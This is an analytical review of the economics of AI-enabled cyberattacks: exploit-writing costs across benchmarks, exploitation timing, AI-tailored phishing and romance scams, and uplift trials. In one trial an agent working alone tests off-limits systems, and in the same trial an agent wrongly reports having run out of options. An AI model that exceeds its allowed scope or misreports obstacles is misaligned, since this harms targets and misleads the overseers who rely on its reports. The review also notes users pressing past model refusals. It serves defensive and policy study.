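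| New kinds of victim | Small organisations, and people whose languages attackers used to neglect | Well-defended organisations that patch promptly, and users of obscure software |
| Working life of an exploit | The same or longer | Shorter, as new exploits replace old ones |
| Price of a new exploit | Steady or higher, because each one earns more | Lower, because supply has grown |

The number of victims per exploit is the most direct measure, since in the invented example it rises from three groups to ten when adaptation becomes cheaper and stays at three when building becomes cheaper. But it is hard to count. Zhuo and colleagues point out that signature-based defences work best against well-known attacks. If a model changes an exploit for every victim, the records may miss some versions or treat them as different attacks, which would make adaptation look like building.

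Counts of zero-days are also hard to interpret. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Google recorded 90 that attackers used in 2025. A higher number in later years would fit cheaper building, but it could also mean that cheaper adaptation had made each zero-day more profitable. The number might even stay low while build costs collapsed, because attackers have other ways in, such as buying a working password. In the Verizon data that Pesoli and colleagues cite, 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with abused login details and 16% with phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages.

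Prices could help separate the two explanations, since cheaper adaptation should raise what buyers will pay and cheaper building should increase supply. But Pesoli and colleagues warn against inferring production costs from market prices, which also reflect scarcity, legal risk and whether the buyer gets exclusive use. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, and lucavauda gives the same upper figure for August 2026. If so, the most expensive exploits have not become cheaper, though advertised offers do not show how many exploits a broker buys or what it pays for them.

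Defenders' own use of AI could also increase attacks on known flaws, even if each flaw takes as much work to exploit as before, because every published fix gives attackers another flaw to start from. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and that Mythos Preview had identified 271 flaws for a single version of the browser. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a better guide than the total, because cheaper adaptation should raise the share as well.

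## What does it cost to turn a known flaw into a working attack?

In early 2024, an AI agent could turn a published flaw from a small set into a working attack for about $9 in model fees, according to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). A "one-day" vulnerability is a known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The researchers also ran the agent without the published description of each flaw, so the study directly compares adapting an attack with finding one.

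### With and without the description

The researchers took 14 flaws from the CVE list, the main public register of known flaws, and one from an academic paper. They gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the published description of each flaw and five attempts to exploit it on a private copy of the software. The agent succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%). Nine other models and two conventional scanning programs exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one flaw (7%).

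The model and the software were the same both times, so the drop from 87% to 7% shows how much harder the task became when the agent had no description and had to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

The descriptions probably helped the agent write the exploits as well as find the flaws. Without them, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one. At the success rate it had with descriptions, it should have exploited about four.

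A run with the description cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need 30 minutes at $50 an hour, or $25. That estimate looks low, because *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. At the same wage, that would cost $250.

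The agent took nearly as many steps without the descriptions as with them, so its fees were probably similar. Five attempts at each of the 15 flaws would then have cost about $264 either way. The agent exploited 13 flaws with the descriptions, at about $20 each, but only one without them.

With only fifteen flaws tested, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98% with the descriptions and from almost zero to 32% without them. The descriptions clearly helped, but the sample is too small to show whether they doubled the success rate or multiplied it many times over. GPT-4's success does not seem to come from information about the flaws in its training data, because it exploited 9 of the 11 that became public after that data ended.

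### Larger tests

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2025) made the same comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Given five attempts, agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 25% of the flaws with a description and up to 13% without one. Each attempt cost between $0.60 and $1.70. The description seems to have mattered much less than in 2024, but the test counted any successful attack, even one that used a different flaw from the one being tested. One agent did better without descriptions because it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones described.

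CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is far larger, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it, normally by crashing the program. A crash proves that the flaw is there but does not give an attacker control, so success on CyberGym is only a step toward an exploit. The best model on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws, and GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% of a random subset of 300. A full run cost about $3,000, or $11 per success at Claude Sonnet 4's rate.

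Wang and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-4.1, without the descriptions. Its success rate fell from about 9.4% to 3.5%. Of the 142 flaws published after the model's training data ended, it triggered eight with the descriptions and five without them.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that tries to rebuild vulnerable software from public information, exploit it and write a check that the exploit worked. It succeeded on 428 (51%) of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If that average covers the failures too, each success cost about $5.40. For comparison, the paper cites a project in which 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

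Several tests from 2026 start from the patch, which is often all an attacker has in the first hours after a fix comes out. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that wrote demonstration exploits for flaws in JavaScript code. Working from patches alone, it succeeded on 58.4% of flaws with a small, older model, with fees of 9 cents per flaw tried, or about 15 cents per success. With a newer model, it succeeded on 79.5%, with fees of 25 cents per flaw tried, or about 31 cents per success.

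Exploiting harder software costs much more. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which the agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports results on 869 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 129 at $35.43 per task, or about $239 per success. The paper's own system, running on the open-weight model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 157 at about $116 per success. With the older GLM-5.2, it succeeded on 79 at about $53 per success. The newer model therefore produced 78 more exploits for roughly $14,000 more, or $180 each, which suggests that the cost per exploit rises quickly once an attacker has used up the easy flaws.

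*ExploitBench* (2026) tests AI models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Public models could reach the faulty code for nearly every flaw, but most stalled before gaining control. An unreleased model gained full control on 18. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a later comparison on the same benchmark, in which the restricted Claude Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%.

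The most expensive successes were on Windows. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 21 patched Windows flaws, and it exploited eight of them for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. Each exploit gave full control to someone who already had limited access to the machine. In the same project, the model used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows for about $2,200, or $122 each. The cost per success was therefore about 16 times as high for full control as for a crash.

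Open-weight models can now do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

| Test | What counted as success | Successes | Approximate model fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|
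| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | Exploit, given the description | 13 of 15 flaws | $9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Any successful attack on the web application, given the description | Up to 10 of 40 | $20–$34 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Triggering the flaw, given the description | 17.9% of 1,507 | $11 |
| Ullah and colleagues, 2025 | Rebuilt software and a working exploit | 428 of 841 | $3–$5 |
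| *PoCEvolve*, 2026 | Demonstration exploit, given the patch | 58–80% | $0.15–$0.31 |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, 2026 | Working exploit, given a triggering input | 157 of 869 | $116 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Firefox exploit, given the fix | Six releases | $1,000 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Full control of Windows, given the patch | 8 of 21 flaws | $2,000 |

Several of these prices are calculated from published totals, and they do not form a trend because most of the later tests involved harder tasks. It is more useful to compare them with the cost of human labour on work of similar difficulty. Under RAND's pre-AI salary assumptions, the median 22 days of exploit writing cost about $12,700, roughly six times the price of a Windows exploit in 2026. The ratio is only approximate because RAND's developers worked on different flaws and its estimate left out failures.

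### Has the gap narrowed?

Providing the flaw's published description raised GPT-4's success rate 13-fold in 2024, but raised success only two- or threefold in the 2025 tests. These ratios are weak evidence of a trend, because they come from different tasks and models, and the 2025 success rates were low even with the description. Most of the 2026 tests do not repeat the comparison, because they give the agent a known flaw or its patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, does test discovery, together with triggering and patching, on 920 flaws from 139 projects.

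Real software provides better evidence that the gap has narrowed. Lbath and colleagues rated how much AI systems could do without human help in discovering flaws and, separately, in validating them, which includes writing exploits. Agents first did both unaided around June 2025, and most of their results held up. They reached an expert's accuracy at both in August 2025, and open-weight models had done the same by October 2026.

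That rating measures the share of an agent's reports that are correct. It can't measure how many flaws the agent missed, because nobody knows how many there were. It also doesn't compare costs. An agent could be as accurate at finding flaws as at exploiting published ones, and still spend far more on finding them. Starting from a published flaw should remain cheaper, but it is unclear how much cheaper it is with current models.

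### What a price per success leaves out

Most of these prices include failed runs, but the average can be far from the price for a particular flaw. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered seven every time. In a separate test with three attempts each, it never triggered four of the 18. An attacker who can use any flaw pays roughly the average price, while one who needs a particular flaw may pay much less or end up without a working attack.

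The prices also omit the time of the experts who prepared the tests. Zhu and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 hours per flaw setting up the software and reproducing the exploit themselves. At $50 an hour, that is $250 to $1,200, far more than the model's fees. A real attacker would not have to do all of this, because the victim has already installed the software, but would still need somewhere to test the exploit. Building the agent also takes expertise. Ullah and colleagues found that o3, an advanced OpenAI model at the time, could not complete their task for any of the flaws without the system they had built around it. They released that system publicly, so nobody has to build it again.

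Researchers also choose flaws they can reproduce. Fang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used only open-source software and dropped any flaw they could not get to work. CyberGym contains only memory errors that an automated tool had already found, mostly in programs written in C or C++. Attackers have to work from vaguer records. Ullah and colleagues cite research finding that missing details can reduce the chance of reproducing a flaw by up to 44%. The Windows test avoided the bias toward open-source software, but it covered only one type of flaw.

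Finally, the agents worked on isolated copies of the software, with no security team trying to stop them. Xiao and colleagues note that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox test ran on only one component of the browser. Pesoli and colleagues argue for similar reasons that the price of an exploit reliable enough for real operations will not fall to the cost of running a model. The fees in the table are best read as the price of one stage of an attack. Even so, these fees alone would rarely stop a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars.

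### How soon attacks follow publication

If exploits have become this cheap, attackers should be using known flaws sooner. Published measurements of the delay disagree wildly:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock, a public data set | Publication to first trusted exploit | Median of 771 days in 2018 and 0 days in 2025–2026 |
| Mandiant, a security company owned by Google | Patch to first observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
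| Lbath and colleagues | Publication to listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, for flaws listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Publication to earliest evidence of exploitation, where the evidence came later | Median of 298 days |

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which includes the Zero Day Clock figures, warns that they do not prove AI caused the fall. Part of the fall may not be real if the data set groups flaws by year of publication, because recent years can then include only flaws that attackers used quickly. A flaw published in January 2026, for example, could not have waited 771 days by the end of that year. Lbath and colleagues found no trend when they gave every flaw the same 90 days, which avoids this problem but excludes the slow attacks that made up much of the older record.

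Mandiant's average fell most before 2023, when AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software. The 2025 average is negative, meaning that attacks typically began before the patch came out, so it reflects zero-days as well as faster work on known flaws. Exploit code appearing sooner in public would be a more direct sign that exploits had become cheaper to write, but Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared later. The median delay was one to two days from 2020 to 2025 and five days in 2026.

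Recorded exploitation dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation for Luxembourg's public incident response centre. Nearly two-thirds of the exploitation dates were the dates a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the attacks began. Only 875 came from a first-hand observation of an attack. In an early version of the data, 40% of the dates marked the publication of exploit code rather than an attack. Correcting this error, together with the resulting change in the sample, cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before they were published from 458 to 86.

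The timing data so far provide little evidence that AI has made attacks faster. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, although individual incidents confirm that attackers use them. Their figures for 2026 cover only flaws published by mid-July, so they would miss a change in the autumn. The median may also be a poor measure of AI's effect. If half of the attacks in the 90-day group already appeared within five days, cutting the work from days to hours could hardly change the median. The effect of cheaper exploits would more likely appear as attacks on flaws that attackers would previously have ignored.

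Mosk's study is an early test of that. From April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US technology firms access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. The number of published flaws in their software more than doubled relative to that of Chinese and Russian firms without access, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The study follows flaws for at most three months and relies on the same kinds of catalogue, so it could have missed slow or undetected attacks. But if criminals had been turning every new patch into an exploit by the spring of 2026, the number of exploited flaws should have risen.

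## How much does AI cut the cost of tailoring attacks to people?

An attacker who deceives people doesn't need to write an exploit. The fraud may be decades old, so most of the work is tailoring it to each victim and keeping up the deception until that person pays. Before AI, people had to do all of this by hand.

### Why scammers put most readers off

Sending a fraudulent email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes labour. The largest cost, according to the statistics blog StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), is dealing with people who reply and later drop out without paying. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), treats these people as the attacker's false positives, like healthy patients who test positive for a disease. The expected profit from *N* people is

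*N* · [*d* · *t* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*].

Here *d* is the share of people who would eventually pay, *t* is the share of those payers the attacker pursues, and *G* is the gain from each payer pursued. The attacker also mistakenly pursues a share *f* of everyone else, at a cost of *C* each.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would pay $2,000, and each wasted pursuit costs $20 in labour. Pursuing all 1,000 people would lose about $18,000. To break even, the attacker has to avoid at least 90% of the people who will never pay, without losing the one who will. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune screens out most of these people for free, because sceptics delete it and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

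If AI cut the cost of a wasted pursuit to 20 cents, the attacker could pursue all 1,000 people and make about $1,800. The attacker would then have much less reason to put anyone off, and a believable, personal message would make more sense than an absurd one.

### Four cents instead of half an hour

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured what automation saves. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, who gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive marketing emails. Each person was in one of four groups of about 25:

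| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

When the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four people, it took them 34 minutes per person. That is about $19 of labour at the US wage used in the study, or $3 at the Russian wage. The AI did it for about 4 cents, and its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants.

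The tie between AI and human experts doesn't show that individual tailoring works better than a message that fits the group. The experts wrote one email that suited students and researchers in general and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The groups were also small, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

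Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, after subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. Under their middle assumptions and Russian wages, AI phishing made $95 an hour, while human experts' phishing lost $2. Their headline claim is that AI raises profits by up to 50 times, but a gap that large appears only under the most favourable assumptions, which give $339 an hour for AI and $6 for the experts.

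Automation also requires building a tool, which the researchers estimate costs $16,120. Under the middle assumptions, an attacker would have to target about 10,000 people to recover that cost.

### A test on 7,741 university staff

A much larger field experiment found smaller effects. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) added AI-tailored emails to the regular phishing training at a German university. The AI used only each person's email address and web search results. Tailoring cost about 3 cents per email.

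The study reports that tailoring raised the click rate 2.74 times, and an announcement by BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts the figure at 2.4. Both figures overstate the effect of tailoring. Everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, but most of those who received a generic one had none, and the two kinds of people did not behave alike. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

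| Email | Recipients | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | Public information online | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Tailored by AI | Public information online | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Generic | Public information online | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| Generic | No public information | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among similar people, AI tailoring raised the click rate about 1.8-fold. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 4.5-fold increase in Heiding and colleagues' small study.

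A senior security researcher who tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each person, got more than twice the AI's click rate. The AI improved on generic emails by about a quarter as much as the researcher did, but it cost between a twentieth and a hundredth as much, depending on the wage.

AI writing alone made little difference. Across all recipients, 3.7% clicked on a generic email written by AI and 4.1% on one written by a person. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study at a large organisation, also found that AI-written phishing worked about as well as human-written phishing.

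More information about a person did not help either. The third of recipients with the most detailed profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for the other two-thirds. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI tended to paraphrase long profiles loosely, which made the emails less specific. People with a large public presence may also be warier, although they responded to generic emails only slightly less often.

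Several features of the experiment probably lowered the click rates. The staff had been trained and knew that test emails were coming, and the researchers used small open-weight models, much weaker than the best available in 2026. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, which probably raised the rates.

### Fitting the group or the individual

Before AI, attackers could already get some of the benefit of tailoring with little effort, because a single pretext can suit a whole university. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a test on 7,225 undergraduates in which a pretext that fitted student life drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the test's emails.

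Personal details can make an email less effective. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, tested AI-tailored emails in a professional services firm. The tailored emails did better than generic ones from earlier campaigns. But more people completed the requested action when emails were tailored to the organisation rather than the individual, perhaps because too much personal detail made people suspicious. A cheaper model did as well as a more advanced one.

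*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a thesis from Milan, found a substantially higher click rate among students for individually tailored emails than for a generic one. However, the students who received the tailored emails had filled in a form to take part, while the university's IT department supplied the list for the generic email, so some of the difference could come from who was in each group.

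The price of tailoring also limits who will use it. Three cents is about 1,000 times what the spammer in Herley's earlier example could afford to spend personalising each message, so the cheapest kinds of spam may well stay generic. AI tailoring suits attackers who expect to earn more from each victim but could not pay a person to research every target.

### Conversations that last for weeks

Some frauds need far more labour than a single email. In "romance-baiting", a scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks or months before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did the messaging.

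As Herley's model predicts, the workers dropped people who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply, to save time for more promising victims. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies, but none described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than replacing them with AI.

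To see whether AI could do the job, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, both of whom the volunteers thought were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten people (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

The study was small, and another ten volunteers had dropped out before the end. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who probably had less skill and motivation than real scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. In the real operations, senior staff take over to extract the money, and insiders considered that stage too important to leave to AI.

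### From a click to a loss

Tailored deception is the clearest case so far of AI making an attack cheaper to adapt, because the deception itself isn't new and researchers have compared the cost of tailoring it with a person and with a model. The evidence that cheaper tailoring causes larger losses is much weaker, because none of these experiments measured how much money was lost.

A criminal's email first has to get past filters, which the experiments often bypassed. Content filters may stop few of these emails, since the German university's system flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it. But a victim who clicks may still refuse to enter a password, and a stolen password may be useless if the account requires a second proof of identity. A company can require a second employee to approve a payment, or require staff to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Banks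 may also stop or reverse the transfer.

Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing. These range from 0.6% to 7.9%, a 13-fold difference that is much larger than the 1.8-fold gain from tailoring in the German experiment. If their middle rate of 2.35% and their payoff of $136 per victim are right, the extra clicks in Germany would be worth about 15 cents per email, well above the 3 cents that tailoring cost. At 0.6%, they would be worth about 4 cents, leaving almost no profit. These estimates leave out the labour of turning a click into money. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, cites earlier research that found phishing generally unprofitable except for people who are very willing to take risks.

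Tailoring may also add little when an attacker needs only one person in a large organisation to click. If employees act independently and click at the German rates, tailoring emails to 50 people raises the chance of at least one click from about 95% to more than 99%, while in a firm of ten it raises the chance from 45% to 67%. Tailoring should matter most against small organisations or particular people, and in frauds where each victim pays separately.

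### What fraud statistics can show

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the news site PPC Land. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, compared with $8.6 billion for all investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

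These figures depend on what victims noticed. A victim may recognise a faked video afterwards, but is unlikely to know whether a model wrote a scammer's messages. The FBI said its count might be too low. It could also include complaints that mention AI even though the fraud would have succeeded without it.

Total losses rose 26% in 2025. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss per complaint therefore rose only about 7%. Cheaper tailoring might produce more victims with similar losses, but so would almost any growth in online fraud. Phishing reports to the FBI had already risen from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, though ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

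In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. If tailoring is the main obstacle, this should be one of the first frauds to grow. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported losses of $3 billion in 2025, barely more than the $2.9 billion in 2023. Attempts could have increased without showing up in these figures, because better payment controls may have stopped more of them and the FBI counts only the cases people report.

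## Do people with AI carry out attacks they could not manage alone?

Most people can write a fraudulent email, so in phishing AI mainly saves labour. Few people have the skills to break into a computer network, and AI might let others do it too. RAND tested this in a randomised trial with 2025 chatbots and found little benefit. A few months later, AI agents solved the trial's challenges almost by themselves.

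### RAND's trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned it because it knew little about how AI affects attackers who are not experts. Some participants were novices and others had a technical background. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack.

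On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in finishing a whole chain were statistically insignificant, so they could plausibly be due to chance alone.

A small trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the effect is real. If 20% of novices would finish the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, a trial would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, even counting the technical participants. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 people per group. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point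 difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

The harder chains were also uninformative, in their case because hardly anyone could finish them. When so few people can finish a task, a trial cannot show whether AI makes finishing more likely, and a larger sample helps only a little.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue without making them much better at every later step. Help with early steps has little effect on the number of complete attacks. If novices had a 50% chance of passing the first stage of a three-stage chain and a 20% chance of passing each of the other two, 2% would finish. If AI raised their chance at the first stage to 90%, 3.6% would finish. That is nearly twice as many, but the difference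 is far too small for this trial to detect.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they compare only the people who succeeded. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the real gain in speed could be larger.

The models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people, or about one in five AI users, had to follow up three or more times. An attacker using a model with weaker safeguards might therefore have got more help than the trial measured.

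### The same challenges with agents

RAND then gave its challenges to agents running on two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, while the people in the trial had had eight hours. The model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

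RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so this was not a second trial with novices. But their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only a little, to deal with frozen processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install such an agent could do the same. That seems likely, but it would take another trial to show how many novices would install the agent, notice when it was stuck and keep going.

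One agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. The fees and times may therefore be slightly lower than they would be for an attacker who starts from nothing. But a real attacker's agent could get the same head start if the organisation hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

### Helping a person and replacing one

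The trial and the retest look contradictory only if they measured the same thing. The trial measured uplift, which for the chance of success is

uplift = *P*(person with AI) − *P*(person alone).

The retest measured *P*(agent), the chance that an agent succeeds with almost no human help. Good advice from a chatbot helps only if the person understands it, follows it correctly and doesn't give up. An agent does the work itself, so a novice's lack of skill matters much less.

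Someone who can start an agent and leave it alone should do at least as well as the agent. The agent's success rate was close to 100% on RAND's challenges, while the success rate for a person working alone was close to zero on the harder chains. For a novice who can run the agent, uplift on those chains could therefore have risen from almost nothing to nearly 100 percentage points within a year.

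The models also improved between the two studies, so the results do not show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act. Agents were already doing useful work in 2025. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested them against penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The cheaper of two agents cost $18.21 an hour in model fees, or about $38,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, while the average US penetration tester earned about $125,000 a year. The other agent cost $59 an hour and found a similar number of flaws. The fees don't include the wages of anyone supervising the agent.

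Replacing a person with AI also changes how the human work grows with the number of targets. An attacker who needs eight hours for each target can attack five in a 40-hour week. The 2.2-fold speed-up that RAND estimated for novices would raise that to 11, but each target would still take more than three hours of somebody's time. An attacker who only has to start agents and restart the ones that freeze can run many at once. In Herley's terms, replacement could therefore make a non-scalable attack scalable, which a speed-up alone would not do.

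### What a person still adds

Agents do not always do better alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One member of each pair could use a coding agent and the other had no AI. All of them spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated company network, in which only one outer section was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, and experts checked every reported finding:

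| Result | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity, average | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Got a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer section, but 65% of those with the agent got further, compared with 15% of those without it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, although with 20 people per group the true gap could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percentage points. The model fees were roughly $7.50, or about 5% of each participant's pay.

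Working alone, the agent found more than the average person in either group, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on one program in the outer section, where it found many flaws that didn't help it get any further. People with the agent intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each, and in nearly half of those cases they told it what to do next. One participant kept going after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and the agent later got in. Another accepted a similar report and stopped.

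RAND's agents needed almost no such direction. But Yu and colleagues used a different model and an open-ended task. Their attacker had to decide what was worth pursuing, whereas a capture-the-flag challenge has a definite goal. They also ran the agent on its own only once, so a second run might have gone better. Still, their result suggests that an agent can replace most of an attacker's technical labour before it can replace the attacker's judgment about where to spend time.

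That judgment may come with experience, and the trial did not select participants for inexperience. It therefore shows that agents greatly extend what people with some background can do, but it is weaker evidence about complete beginners. AI also did not make the best attackers better. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135. Two people without AI entered the internal network by a route that none of the AI users managed to exploit.

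### Who gains most?

RAND's results suggest that novices gain most from AI, but data from the security-training company Hack The Box suggest that people of intermediate skill do. Teams using AI had their largest advantage, 3.89 times, on challenges of medium difficulty. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage was 1.69 times, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in skill or effort. Hack The Box also sells training to the security teams it advises.

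In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI agent on five competition challenges and solved four. Only one in four of the competition entrants in the comparison solved the one the engineer did not solve. The engineer was also the researcher, and one person's results cannot show what most beginners would achieve.

These findings are compatible if what limits people differs from task to task. A beginner gains most from AI on a task that the AI can finish by itself. On a harder task, AI may be useful only to someone who can tell when it has gone wrong, and an expert may already be able to do everything it offers. As agents improve, they can finish more tasks by themselves.

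### New to the attacker

RAND's challenges all had known solutions, because somebody had to design them and check that they worked, so completing one was new only to the novice. One of the trial's three areas was finding and exploiting flaws, which would count as building if the flaws were unknown. Finding a flaw that an organiser left on purpose is much weaker evidence of an ability to build, because the flaw is certain to exist and to be within reach of the intended participants.

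The retest is more informative about adaptation. Unskilled attackers used to need code written by more skilled programmers, even to exploit a publicly known flaw. Agents can now write and run such code on demand, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already attack many unpatched systems or will soon be able to. An agent that did this for a few dollars would be far cheaper than most exploits on the Russian forum Allodi studied, and its user would not need to find a seller.

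Yu and colleagues' trial tested another kind of adaptation, since attackers must work out how a particular network fits together to get further into it. The attackers of Ukraine's power grid spent many months on this. The trial's simulated network, explored in eight hours, was far simpler, but the large difference between the two groups suggests that agents can reduce this work too.

AI may also make attackers more alike. Of the 13 AI users who reached the internal network, 12 first got in through the same program, so a defender who closed that route would have stopped or delayed most of them. Attackers who rely on the same model may reuse the same openings, much as mass attackers used to rely on the same few exploits.

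### Trials and the pace of AI

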